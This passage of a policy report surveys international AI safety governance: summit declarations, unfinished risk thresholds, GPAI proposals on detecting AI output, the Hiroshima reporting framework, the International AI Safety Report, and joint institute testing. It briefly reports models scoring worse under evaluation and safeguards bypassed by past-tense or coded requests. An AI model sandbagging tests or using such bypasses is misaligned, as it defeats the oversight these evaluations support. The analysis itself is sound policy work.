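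Another difficulty is that the aviation limit concerns how often harm occurs, while most AI companies set limits on what a model can do. Testing a model is not enough to convert one kind of limit into the other, because the frequency of harm also depends on how many people attempt it. Suppose that 50 people a year try to make a biological weapon, and that a model raises each person's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. The expected number of extra successes is 50 × 0.002 = 0.1 a year, or one a decade. If only five people a year try, the expected number falls to one a century. Even a perfect uplift trial would measure only the 0.002, so two governments could accept the same test result and still disagree tenfold about the risk.

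Participants saw some common ground in companies' frameworks, which often cover the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. But the session produced no proposed thresholds. The organisers' account ended with open questions about how to measure thresholds, how to build consensus and what to do when a model crosses a threshold.

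The 27 governments therefore reached the Paris summit without shared proposals, and neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contains the word "threshold". In August 2025 the final paper from the OECD exercise, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), still found it "unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate". More than two years after Seoul, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) found that definitions of thresholds were still largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

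The technical obstacles explain why the governments could not agree on a number in nine months. But the leaders could have set a later date or asked the OECD to continue, and they probably let the subject drop largely for political reasons. By February 2025 the United States had a new government with little interest in safety agreements, and the French hosts had a different agenda.

### The Paris statement

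The AI Action Summit took place on 10 and 11 February 2025, with participants from more than 100 countries. The joint statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) has six priorities, including wider access to AI, innovation without excessive market concentration, good jobs and environmental sustainability. Safety is part of another priority, which is to make AI open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy.

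The Paris statement also has a short paragraph on safety. The signatories accepted that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", but did not ask whether companies had kept them, although the deadline for publishing frameworks had just arrived. They promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity", such as false or misleading content, and to continue work on transparency. They did not mention biological weapons or the evasion of human oversight.

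The summit produced more on other subjects. Founding members launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The summit was the first in the series to discuss AI's energy use, and participants welcomed an observatory on the subject with the International Energy Agency. They also planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work.

The Canadian list of signatories has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, but HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a total of 64. China and India signed. Six of the 27 countries behind the Seoul thresholds plan are missing from the Canadian list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States.

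The British government complained that the statement was too weak. In a letter to another member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security". Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. According to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025), Downing Street also said that the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", and denied that it was following the United States.

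Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. The official reason does fit the text, which contains nothing on national security. But Britain wrote and signed the Bletchley Declaration, which was also vague about governance, so the lack of practical detail is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

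The Law Gazette reported that the United States declined to give its reasons. Many observers suspected that the administration disliked the language on diversity and inclusion, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. The best public evidence of the administration's thinking is Vice President Vance's speech, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago".

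Vance's main points were that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, that AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and that the administration would make sure AI created jobs. He argued that restricting development would unfairly benefit established companies, and criticised the EU's rules on online content and data protection for the costs they placed on American firms. The Spectator introduced its transcript, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, with his line that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

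Vance did support some international rules, saying that countries needed "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI instead of strangling it. A year later in New Delhi, the American delegation was more opposed to international rules.

### The New Delhi declaration and company commitments

Governments endorsed an even weaker text on safety at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published in full by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, has seven themes, which the hosts called chakras. The closest to safety is "Secure and Trusted AI", under which the governments agreed that "advancing secure, trustworthy and robust AI is foundational to building trust". They also recognised the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policies that enable innovation while promoting the public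 interest.

The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". The Bletchley declaration had referred to catastrophic harm, while the New Delhi declaration says it is important to deepen understanding of "potential security aspects". It uses the word "voluntary" ten times. A government could endorse the declaration without asking a developer to test, report or withhold anything.

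The only new safety initiative in the declaration is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that countries can adapt to their own needs. The Global Partnership on AI planned to contribute to it, according to the OECD's *Summary statement of the GPAI Co-Chairs* (2026). The collection could help governments that want to test models but lack the tools, though its use is voluntary.

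Officials had settled the security wording before the leaders arrived. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated 10 February, has the same two paragraphs under the security heading as the final declaration. The summit therefore did not weaken this wording, though the draft does not show what earlier rounds of negotiation had removed.

Published totals differ because countries endorsed the declaration over several days. By 21 February, 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations had endorsed it. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, raising the total to 91 endorsements, according to Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact*. Of the 27 countries that planned shared thresholds at the Seoul summit, all but Nigeria and Türkiye are on the embassy's list.

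Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* found the American endorsement noteworthy because the United States had refused to sign in Paris and was withdrawing from several international organisations. The endorsement is less surprising given that the governments promised in the declaration to cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty", and that every initiative was optional.

Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation and heads the White House science and technology office, made the limits of that endorsement clear. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). He argued that rules for AI should be local because they have to serve the needs of particular people, and that central control in the name of safety would make it easier to use AI for tyranny. Like Vance, he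 said that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies. He added that it keeps developing countries out of the AI economy.

Kratsios said that policies protecting the public interest were necessary to earn people's trust, and he supported national legislation to protect children and workers. He also announced an initiative for "industry-led, open, and secure AI agent standards", covering AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. So the American government was still willing to support technical standards, but wanted industry to lead the work and did not want an international body to govern AI.

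Companies made a separate set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *India's AI trajectory from consensus to capability*, by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the participants, along with the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, by the Indian news agency IANS, describes the two commitments. Companies would use anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI to help governments understand its effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They would also strengthen their evaluations of how well models work in different languages and contexts.

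The promise on languages could make models safer. A company that tests its safeguards only in English cannot be sure that they work in Hindi or Swahili, and the Seoul ministers had already recognised that testing methods need to account for linguistic diversity. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcomed the commitment as the first of its kind and the result of years of research and advocacy, though they noted that it was not binding. As IANS describes them, neither commitment deals with severe risks or with the conditions for withholding a model, so they add to the Seoul commitments without strengthening them.

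### Why the hosts widened the agenda

The agenda had begun to widen in Seoul, where the Korean hosts gave innovation and inclusivity the same standing as safety. Lee Jong-Ho, the Korean science minister, presented all three as the goals of AI governance. In Paris, the French hosts wanted AI to serve the public interest and narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. The German broadcaster DW reported that President Macron called for less red tape in his closing speech but also defended regulation as a way to ensure trustworthy AI.

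India focused on whom the summits should serve. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke of a "Global South-led perspective" that would balance innovation "with equity and real-world impact", according to the Indian newspaper DT Next. Few countries have a frontier AI developer, and many have more immediate worries, such as whether AI works in their languages and whether they can afford it. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026) judged the Indian agenda more attentive to the public interest than those of earlier summits, but questioned what the declaration would mean in practice for governance led by the Global South.

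Critics object that the new subjects pushed safety aside. RUSI reported that safety specialists had gone to Paris expecting the hosts to respect the process begun at Bletchley, even if priorities changed. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) argued that safety and security had once defined the summits' agenda but now competed for attention with promises to speed up AI and spread it more widely. It described the New Delhi summit as too crowded to make real progress, and recommended that smaller groups of experts or neighbouring countries develop solutions before taking them to the large summits.

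The record gives some support to that advice. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the American think tank CSIS, calls the Seoul meeting a "mini summit" that took place partly online. Yet the meeting produced the most detailed safety texts in the series. Its timing also helped, because the American government at the time supported the work.

Safety remained on the programme in New Delhi. The Government of India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* describes a session where ministers and safety experts discussed how developing countries could act together to shape safety standards instead of just following them. The discussion led to no specific safety requirement in the declaration.

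A summit can have a broad agenda and still address safety. The Seoul ministers covered low-power chips, small businesses, education and cultural diversity in the same statement as biological weapons and risk thresholds. The later hosts could have kept the unfinished work on thresholds as one item among many, with little effect on their other aims. But the series has no permanent body to carry work from one host to the next, so nobody had the job of putting thresholds back on the agenda. After New Delhi, Partnership on AI, a non-profit separate from the Global Partnership on AI, took on part of that job by promising in *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* to track progress on the commitments from all four summits.

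The table compares what participants agreed at each summit, including the companies' promises.

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | None | Companies to set their own; governments to develop shared proposals | None | None |
| Testing | Ten countries and the EU to work towards outside tests before and after release | Companies to assess models before deployment; governments to work on testing guidelines | Nothing specific | Companies to strengthen tests across languages and contexts |
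| Deadline | None for developers | Company frameworks and government proposals due by the Paris summit | None for safety | None for safety |
| Follow-up body | None for the agreed texts | None named; leaders wanted a network for safety science | None for safety | None; a voluntary platform to share tools |

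## What the Global Partnership on AI has produced

The Global Partnership on AI has the permanent staff that the summits lack. The OECD runs its secretariat in Paris, and research centres in three countries support its experts. But the partnership's main work on safety consists of expert reports that the member governments did not approve. The experts who wrote one such report believe it influenced a clause of the EU's AI Act, and the evidence partly supports them.

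### From a climate-style panel to a partnership

Canada and France proposed the Global Partnership on AI in 2018 as an International Panel on AI, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists assess climate research for governments. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), every G7 country except the United States supported the plan when the leaders discussed it in Biarritz in 2019. Canada and France saw the panel as a check on the free-market American approach to AI, and the first Trump administration had poor relations with both countries.

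The United States reversed its position in 2020, partly to influence the Partnership's design and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The name changed from "Panel" to "Partnership" because the administration wanted no association with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. American officials also supported the OECD as host and suggested its AI Principles as the foundation.

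Fourteen countries and the EU launched the Partnership that June. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* lists India, Mexico, Singapore and all the G7 countries among the founders. A council of ministers took the major decisions. A steering committee of five governments and six non-government representatives drew up work plans, according to Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*.

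The experts worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. No group dealt specifically with frontier AI. Two centres organised the research: CEIMIA in Montreal and Inria, France's national computing institute, in Paris. Japan later added a third at NICT, its communications research institute, in Tokyo. Each government paid for its own centre, so for the first few years Canada and France oversaw nearly all the substantive work.

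### The OECD AI Principles

Every member accepts the OECD AI Principles of 2019, either by adhering to the OECD's recommendation or by agreeing to the same wording in the Partnership's terms of reference. The principles apply to anyone who develops or operates AI and come with advice for governments, but none of this is legally binding.

Under the safety principle, AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle", as quoted in Digital Watch's *The implementation of the EU AI Act*. They should work properly and pose no unreasonable risk in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

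"Lifecycle" is the most useful word in the principle because it extends a developer's responsibility beyond release. "Unreasonable" is the weak point because the principle contains no number or test for what counts as unreasonable. If a medical chatbot recommended a dangerous dose once in every 10,000 conversations, the developer could cite the principle and argue that the chatbot is safer than many human advisers, while a critic could cite it and argue that no such error is acceptable.

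### A proposal to make AI output detectable

The Partnership's experts made a much more specific proposal in July 2023. *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023) argued that developers should not release a new state-of-the-art model until they had demonstrated a reliable way to detect its output. They would also have to give the public a free tool for checking whether the model had produced all or part of a given text, image or other item. The 16 contributors included the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

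The group thought existing and proposed disclosure rules left a gap. A chatbot can tell its user that it is a machine, but the user can then copy its answer into an essay, a product review or a political post without disclosing where it came from. Teachers, social media companies and police would need a way to check such material themselves. The group thought the OECD's transparency principle arguably supported their rule but was not detailed enough for companies to act on.

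The experts suggested that a developer could add a watermark (a hidden pattern that software can recognise), look for statistical features typical of the model's writing, or keep a private log of everything the model generates. With a log, a teacher would paste in a suspicious essay, and the tool would search for close matches, much as plagiarism software searches published work. The experts considered a log harder to defeat by paraphrasing, but it would require the company to store what its users generate and could not be used to identify essays from another company's model. They therefore expected users to need a tool that combined many companies' detectors.

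Knott and colleagues relied mainly on evidence from OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019, and did not build or test a detector themselves. OpenAI and its partners had studied whether people and software could recognise the model's writing. People did badly, while purpose-built software was right about 95% of the time on texts of around 200 words. The software's accuracy fell as low as 74% for versions of the model adapted to a particular subject.

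Even 95% accuracy may be too low for some uses. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, with a detector that is 95% accurate on both AI and student writing. It would correctly flag 95 of the AI essays and wrongly flag 45 of the 900 that students wrote, so almost a third of the students under suspicion would be innocent. The experts left open how accurate a detector would need to be, which developers the rule should cover and how to treat text that a person had edited.

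Some evidence suggests that companies could do better if they chose to. A follow-up article, *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024), cited a newspaper report that OpenAI had an internal detector for ChatGPT that was 99.9% effective on long enough texts. The company had reportedly debated releasing it for two years. One obstacle was that nearly 30% of users in a survey said they would use ChatGPT less if it had reliable detection and a rival did not. If the report was accurate, it supports the case for a rule that applies to every company, because the first to act alone would lose customers.

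### Did the proposal change EU law?

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated output in a machine-readable format and make it "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The experts have claimed some credit for this. Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models*, a later report for the Partnership, that the work "led to additions" to the Act after discussions with policymakers in the European Parliament and Commission. The 2024 article more cautiously described the proposal as influential "along with some allied efforts". Knott is an author of all three publications, so none is an independent account.

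EU legislators clearly did not get the general idea of disclosing AI-generated content from Knott and colleagues' proposal. The Commission's original draft of 2021 required people who used AI to make realistic fake images or recordings to disclose it, and China ordered providers to mark AI-generated content in 2022. On 14 June 2023, the month before the proposal came out, the European Parliament voted for an amendment that developers of generative models should be transparent about the machine origin of their output. Knott and colleagues discussed all of these measures in their 2023 report.

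The wording of the Act is better evidence of the experts' influence. They had complained that the June amendment was too imprecise and asked for an explicit mention of reliable detection. The final article refers to detection and requires the technical solutions to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable". An accompanying recital lists logging among the possible methods. The experts had recommended logging in 2023, and by their own account it had received less attention than watermarking. But other researchers had proposed logging first, and they or their readers could also have suggested it to legislators.

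Legislators left out the strictest parts of the proposal. Under Article 50(2), a provider does not have to demonstrate a detector before release or give the public a free tool, and its solutions need to be reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible". The experts probably helped sharpen a requirement that legislators already wanted, but did not persuade them to make it a condition of release. Testimony from the legislators or successive drafts of the article would be stronger evidence of how much influence the experts had.

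The free public tool has since returned in a voluntary form. On 10 June 2026, independent experts appointed by the EU finished a code of practice on marking AI-generated content. Providers that follow it use at least two layers of marking and generally offer free detection to the public. Paul Friedl welcomed much of the code in *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) but argued that public access also helps forgers, who can keep altering a fake until the detector misses it. Determined forgers can also remove the marks or use a model that adds none.

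Detection is therefore most useful against careless or casual deception. It can make some fraud and disinformation harder, but it does little about the risks that dominated the Bletchley and Seoul summits. For example, labelling instructions for making a pathogen as AI-generated does not make them less dangerous.

### The SAFE project

The Partnership came closer to those risks with its project on the Safety and Assurance of Generative AI, or SAFE. NICT's *SAFE Project* traces it to an October 2023 statement in which G7 leaders decided to cooperate on practical AI projects. Eighteen experts carried out the work, and the OECD put their two reports online in 2025, according to NICT (2025). The experts had planned the reports before the merger with the OECD, so member governments did not put them through the usual approval process, and the reports do not represent those governments' positions.

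The first report, *Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape* (Hodes and Corruble, 2025), described a searchable catalogue that links each risk to possible safeguards. The researchers reviewed academic papers, industry reports and existing databases, then sorted the risks into broad categories such as misuse, wider harm to society and loss of control. They wrote roughly 80 short articles and consulted experts to check them. An article on a risk covers its causes and links to any known safeguards, while an article on a safeguard explains how it works and where it falls short.

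The design would suit an official with a small budget and no technical training. Someone worried about AI-assisted bioterrorism could start with that risk, follow the links to safeguards and see which were still experimental. Hodes and Corruble also wanted to show which risks had no adequate safeguard and might deserve research money. But with only 80 articles, the catalogue may lack a safeguard simply because nobody has written about it yet. They acknowledged that it was not exhaustive.

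The catalogue also does not test the safeguards it lists. Hodes and Corruble cited studies of effectiveness where they had them, but said their main aim was to list what was available, and advised users to consult specialists before choosing. A developer could learn from the catalogue that filters and adversarial testing exist, but not how many attacks a filter must stop before a model is safe to release. The published report had a placeholder where the catalogue's web address should have been.

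The Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai has since expanded the work into a project called GRASP, which the OECD's *AI safety solutions mapping* describes as a partner of SAFE. This has kept the catalogue going, but it is weak evidence of outside demand because the school had led and helped fund the original. The Future of Life Institute supported both projects.

Cortés and colleagues wrote the second SAFE report, on how companies and AI safety institutes check models. They found that developers choose their own validation techniques, none of them certified, and that some institutes keep the details of their methods secret so that nobody can manipulate the results. They also found no universally accepted measures of safety. The researchers could not establish how deep the cooperation between governments and companies is, because much of it takes place in private. Their evidence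 that it exists included the joint British and American evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model before its release.

The most practical suggestion from Cortés and colleagues was that AI companies' incident reports could record which part of a system failed as well as the harm that followed, as engineers' reports do in aviation and nuclear power. They thought companies could do this by extending the web pages where they already report service outages. If a hospital's AI system recommended the wrong drug, for example, a useful report would state whether the patient data was out of date, the model invented an answer or other software passed on the wrong record. Each fault needs a different remedy, and other hospitals might have the same fault. The experts offered this as a possibility and did not supply a reporting format that a standards body could adopt.

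### Why the Partnership joined the OECD

The Partnership's agreement for the OECD to host its secretariat was due to end in December 2023, and talks on a new one failed. Members extended the old agreement by six months while they sought a lasting arrangement, according to the official concept note for the merger, GPAI (2024). A working group that began with 18 members met five times between January and May 2024. It proposed either keeping the existing structure with a secretariat outside the OECD or merging with the OECD's AI work and keeping the Partnership's name. Members chose the merger in March.

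Brookings blamed members' lack of control, unstable funding and frequent staff departures. The centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw the working groups, so other countries felt little ownership of the results. Founders had attracted members by promising that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind, and foreign governments found it almost impossible to give money to centres run by Canada and France. The resulting instability in funding led staff to leave often.

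The Partnership's most fundamental weakness was confusion about its purpose. Many experts had joined expecting to recommend policy, but the American government and some large European ones had insisted from the start that policy was their responsibility and that the Partnership should supply practical tools for carrying it out. Brookings concluded that the misunderstanding frustrated the experts and led to "a dearth of useful outputs". Meanwhile, the OECD's own expert network was producing tools that governments could use, including a definition of AI and a scheme for classifying AI systems.

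The concept note supports much of this account, although diplomats wrote it in more neutral language. It repeatedly states that all members will have an "equal footing", and it requires their approval for the work programme and any report that carries the Partnership's name. The three centres have seats on a steering group that prepares decisions but cannot make them, and they attend the Plenary, the main working body, as observers.

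The merger also solved most of the partnership's funding problem. OECD countries already pay for the organisation's AI work through its core budget, so only the other members pay a separate fee, which officials set at €20,000 a year. Members had previously contributed €54,000 to the secretariat. Six member countries were outside the OECD at the time of the merger, so their fees would raise only €120,000 a year in total. Brookings estimated that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, but the partnership no longer has to raise that much from fees.

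The centres still depend on their governments for money and direction. Science|Business (2024) reported that the merger had turned the Partnership into "just another programme at the OECD", though one where non-OECD countries could influence policy. It regarded this as an unexpected end to the ambitions of President Macron and Prime Minister Trudeau.

Greater control by members makes it harder to publish safety work. The Plenary decides by consensus, so a single government can stop a report from appearing under the Partnership's own name. Experts can still publish under a separate, affiliated brand after members have had three weeks to comment, but the Partnership will not fund the work. Under these rules, the earlier proposal on detection would have needed either the agreement of every member, including the home countries of the companies it would have constrained, or other funding and publication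 under the affiliated brand.

### Work since the merger

Ministers announced the merger in New Delhi on 3 July 2024, and the OECD (2024) hoped to add more developing countries to the 44 members. A new member must accept the OECD's principles, show that it actively promotes responsible AI and be able to nominate qualified experts. All existing members must agree to admit it.

Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, when the Partnership's ministers met alongside the New Delhi summit. Their summary, GPAI (2026), sets out the priorities for future work:

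- track national AI policies and publish live data on computing capacity and investment
- make the Hiroshima reporting framework easier to use and bring in more companies
- study new developments such as AI agents
- add open-source tools to the OECD's catalogue of ways to make AI trustworthy
- write a policy toolkit with countries and regions outside the membership
- examine the effects of AI on farming and other sectors

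Most of this would help governments understand AI and use it well. The Hiroshima framework is the closest to a safety standard, because it concerns what developers do. Ministers did not return to the shared risk thresholds planned in Seoul.

### The Hiroshima code and its reporting framework

The G7 countries began the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, to examine the opportunities and risks of generative AI. Their leaders issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Brookings counted 53 countries in the Friends of the Hiroshima Process, a wider group of supporters.

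The code sets out eleven actions for developers. They should test for risks before and after release, publish what their systems can and cannot do, protect those systems from theft, help users recognise AI-generated content and support international technical standards. They should also share information about incidents with governments, researchers and one another. Cortés and colleagues list the kinds of information to share, such as evaluation reports, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The code covers more subjects than the Seoul commitments but is less specific about when a developer should stop.

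Companies can easily endorse a code of conduct and forget it if nobody monitors them, so the G7 and the OECD created a reporting framework, a questionnaire that companies can choose to answer in public. It covers how they identify and evaluate risks, secure their systems, manage incidents and mark AI-generated content. Because every company answers the same questions, readers can compare the answers more easily than the safety policies that companies published in their own formats before Bletchley.

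Cortés and colleagues wrote that "almost all" developers of advanced AI had submitted reports. They did not define which developers belonged to that group, and the ministers wanted to increase participation in 2026, which suggests that important gaps remained. The companies that take part may also be unrepresentative, because a developer with little to report has a good reason not to participate.

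Nobody outside the companies has to verify the answers. Two developers could both truthfully report that experts attack their models before release, even if one gives ten outside specialists a month with a version that has no safeguards and the other asks three employees to spend an afternoon with the finished product. Readers could tell the two testing efforts apart only if the companies also reported the number of testers, the time and access they had, and what they found.

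Even so, unverified reports have some value because they give employees, journalists and regulators a public description of a company's procedures to compare with its later conduct. Evasive answers also stand out when competitors have answered the same question fully. The reports are good evidence of which practices companies consider respectable enough to claim, but they provide little evidence that the practices work or that staff follow them when a release is running late.

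### Applied research or rules

Defenders of the Partnership can reasonably argue that it should not be judged by the number of rules it has made. Several governments wanted it to help carry out policy they would make elsewhere, a role they summed up as "from policy to practice". Brookings also credited it with a diplomatic success. Membership had almost doubled to 29 before the merger, and Argentina, Brazil and Senegal had joined countries that more often discuss AI among themselves.

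The Partnership's applied role explains why it has no safety standard of its own, but an applied body should produce things that people can use, and its safety work only partly does so. The SAFE catalogue is usable, but its makers are the only group known to have developed it further, and it has no instructions for running a test or criteria for deciding when a model has failed. The reporting framework is in use, but the G7 initiated it and the OECD developed it outside the Partnership's original working groups.

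The proposal on detection is the Partnership's work most likely to have changed what developers must do. It recommended a law and involved no applied research, such as building a tool or running an experiment. Several of the founding governments had not wanted the Partnership's experts to recommend laws.

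## What the shared scientific report and joint tests have shown

The summits have led to two scientific projects, the International AI Safety Report and a series of joint tests by government institutes. The experts behind both have avoided recommending laws. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report found that tests before release do not reliably predict how an AI model will behave in use. The joint tests have shown that skilled laboratories can get clearly different results when testing the same model. The institutes have identified some of the causes, and in July 2026 they completed their first shared guidance on testing.

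### A report that governments commissioned but do not control

The governments at Bletchley Park asked for a shared assessment of the science on advanced AI, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start. An interim version came out in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit, and shorter updates appeared later that year. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, before the New Delhi summit.

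Independent experts write the report, and governments nominate advisers. Bengio and colleagues list advisers from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. A team of more than 30 writers prepares the drafts, and outside specialists read the early ones. The advisers, senior scientists, companies and civil society groups then comment on a full draft. The advisers give only technical feedback, and the writers decide which comments to accept. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

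No government can veto a finding in the report, as one could under the consensus rule of the Global Partnership on AI. But governments can more easily ignore findings they never approved. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers of the 2026 edition. These companies know the most about their own models, but they also have an interest in how the report describes their safeguards.

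China and India nominated advisers for the 2026 edition. The United States was not on the list and withheld its support. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and other American universities still helped write the text, so the loss was more political than scientific. Most of the leading developers are American, and their government has not backed the findings.

The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations because its mandate is to supply evidence for government decisions. It describes an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may choose measures that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to harm. The lack of recommendations probably makes it easier for countries with opposing policies to support the same assessment. It also means the report does not specify how reliable a test must be before a developer can depend on it, which a safety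 standard would have to do.

### What the 2026 edition found about tests and safeguards

Many tests of AI models are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. Bengio and colleagues found that many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model can often find the right answer through a shortcut. In some experiments, models have also performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere. This is a particular problem in tests for dangerous abilities, because a low score is taken as a sign of safety.

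Even an accurate benchmark can miss harms that appear only in use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

Red-teaming, unlike a benchmark, can adapt to the model being tested. But the results depend on who the attackers are, what instructions and tools they have, and how many attempts they make. If the attackers find nothing, the model may be safe, or they may have had too little time or access.

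There is stronger evidence that safeguards help than that they are sufficient. Attacks succeeded less often than a year earlier, but still at a relatively high rate. One project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Researchers also got around some safeguards simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Removing dangerous material from training data looked promising for broad fields of knowledge, but less so for narrow behaviours.

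The International AI Safety Report supports using several layers of safeguards because each one has flaws. Suppose a filter on requests, the model's own training and a filter on answers each stop 90% of attacks. If they fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets through all three. But if a single trick, such as writing the request in code, defeats all three, the extra layers add little protection. Testers therefore need to attack the whole system as well as each part.

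The shared scientific report found little evidence on how well safeguards work across the many ways people use AI, and developers vary widely in how much they disclose. Testing was still a weak point months later. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, said it was "very difficult" to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the settings tested.

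### How the institutes came together

The network of safety institutes grew out of the Seoul Statement of Intent. The leaders in Seoul agreed on the goal of promoting "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network* points out that each country could decide what this meant and how its institute should work.

The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had supported the Seoul statement but take part only through the EU. The network's mission statement describes its members as technical organisations that would help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Members also announced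 a joint statement on risk assessment and more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch.

### One model in three laboratories

The network's first exercise was a trial run in October and November 2024, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta that anyone can download. They used school maths problems and a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that these tests were probably too easy to distinguish between leading models, but the aim was to compare how the institutes tested the same model.

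| Institute | Maths problems correct | Reading score | Method for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples before the maths problems and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, but their first results differed by 6.5 percentage points. After sharing their code and reading through the model's answers together, the teams traced the difference to their different limits on answer length and the different ways their software extracted the final number. If a model solves a problem but reaches the length limit before stating the result, the software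 may mark it wrong.

The correction brought the three scores within 1.6 points of one another. Still, if a standard had required 95%, the model would have passed in Singapore and the United States and narrowly failed in Britain. The British score's margin of error, 0.6 points, was too large to tell whether the model had actually met that standard.

The reading scores differed for another reason: the American team had spent more time improving its instructions. The score, known as F1, combines precision (how much of the model's answer is correct) with recall (how much of the correct answer the model gives):

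F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the correct answer is "Marie Curie" and the model writes "physicist Marie Curie", its recall is 1, its precision is two-thirds and its score is 0.8. An instruction to leave out extra words would raise the score to 1 without adding to the model's knowledge. The British and American scores differed by 9.4 points because the teams had chosen to give the model different amounts of help, and neither team had made a mistake.

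The American institute also tested the model's knowledge in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with less training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. The institute had given it worked examples only in English, which may have contributed to the gap.

### The same requests in ten languages

In its next exercise, published during the Paris summit in February 2025, the network studied whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. It tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral AI, and Google's Gemma 2. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards).

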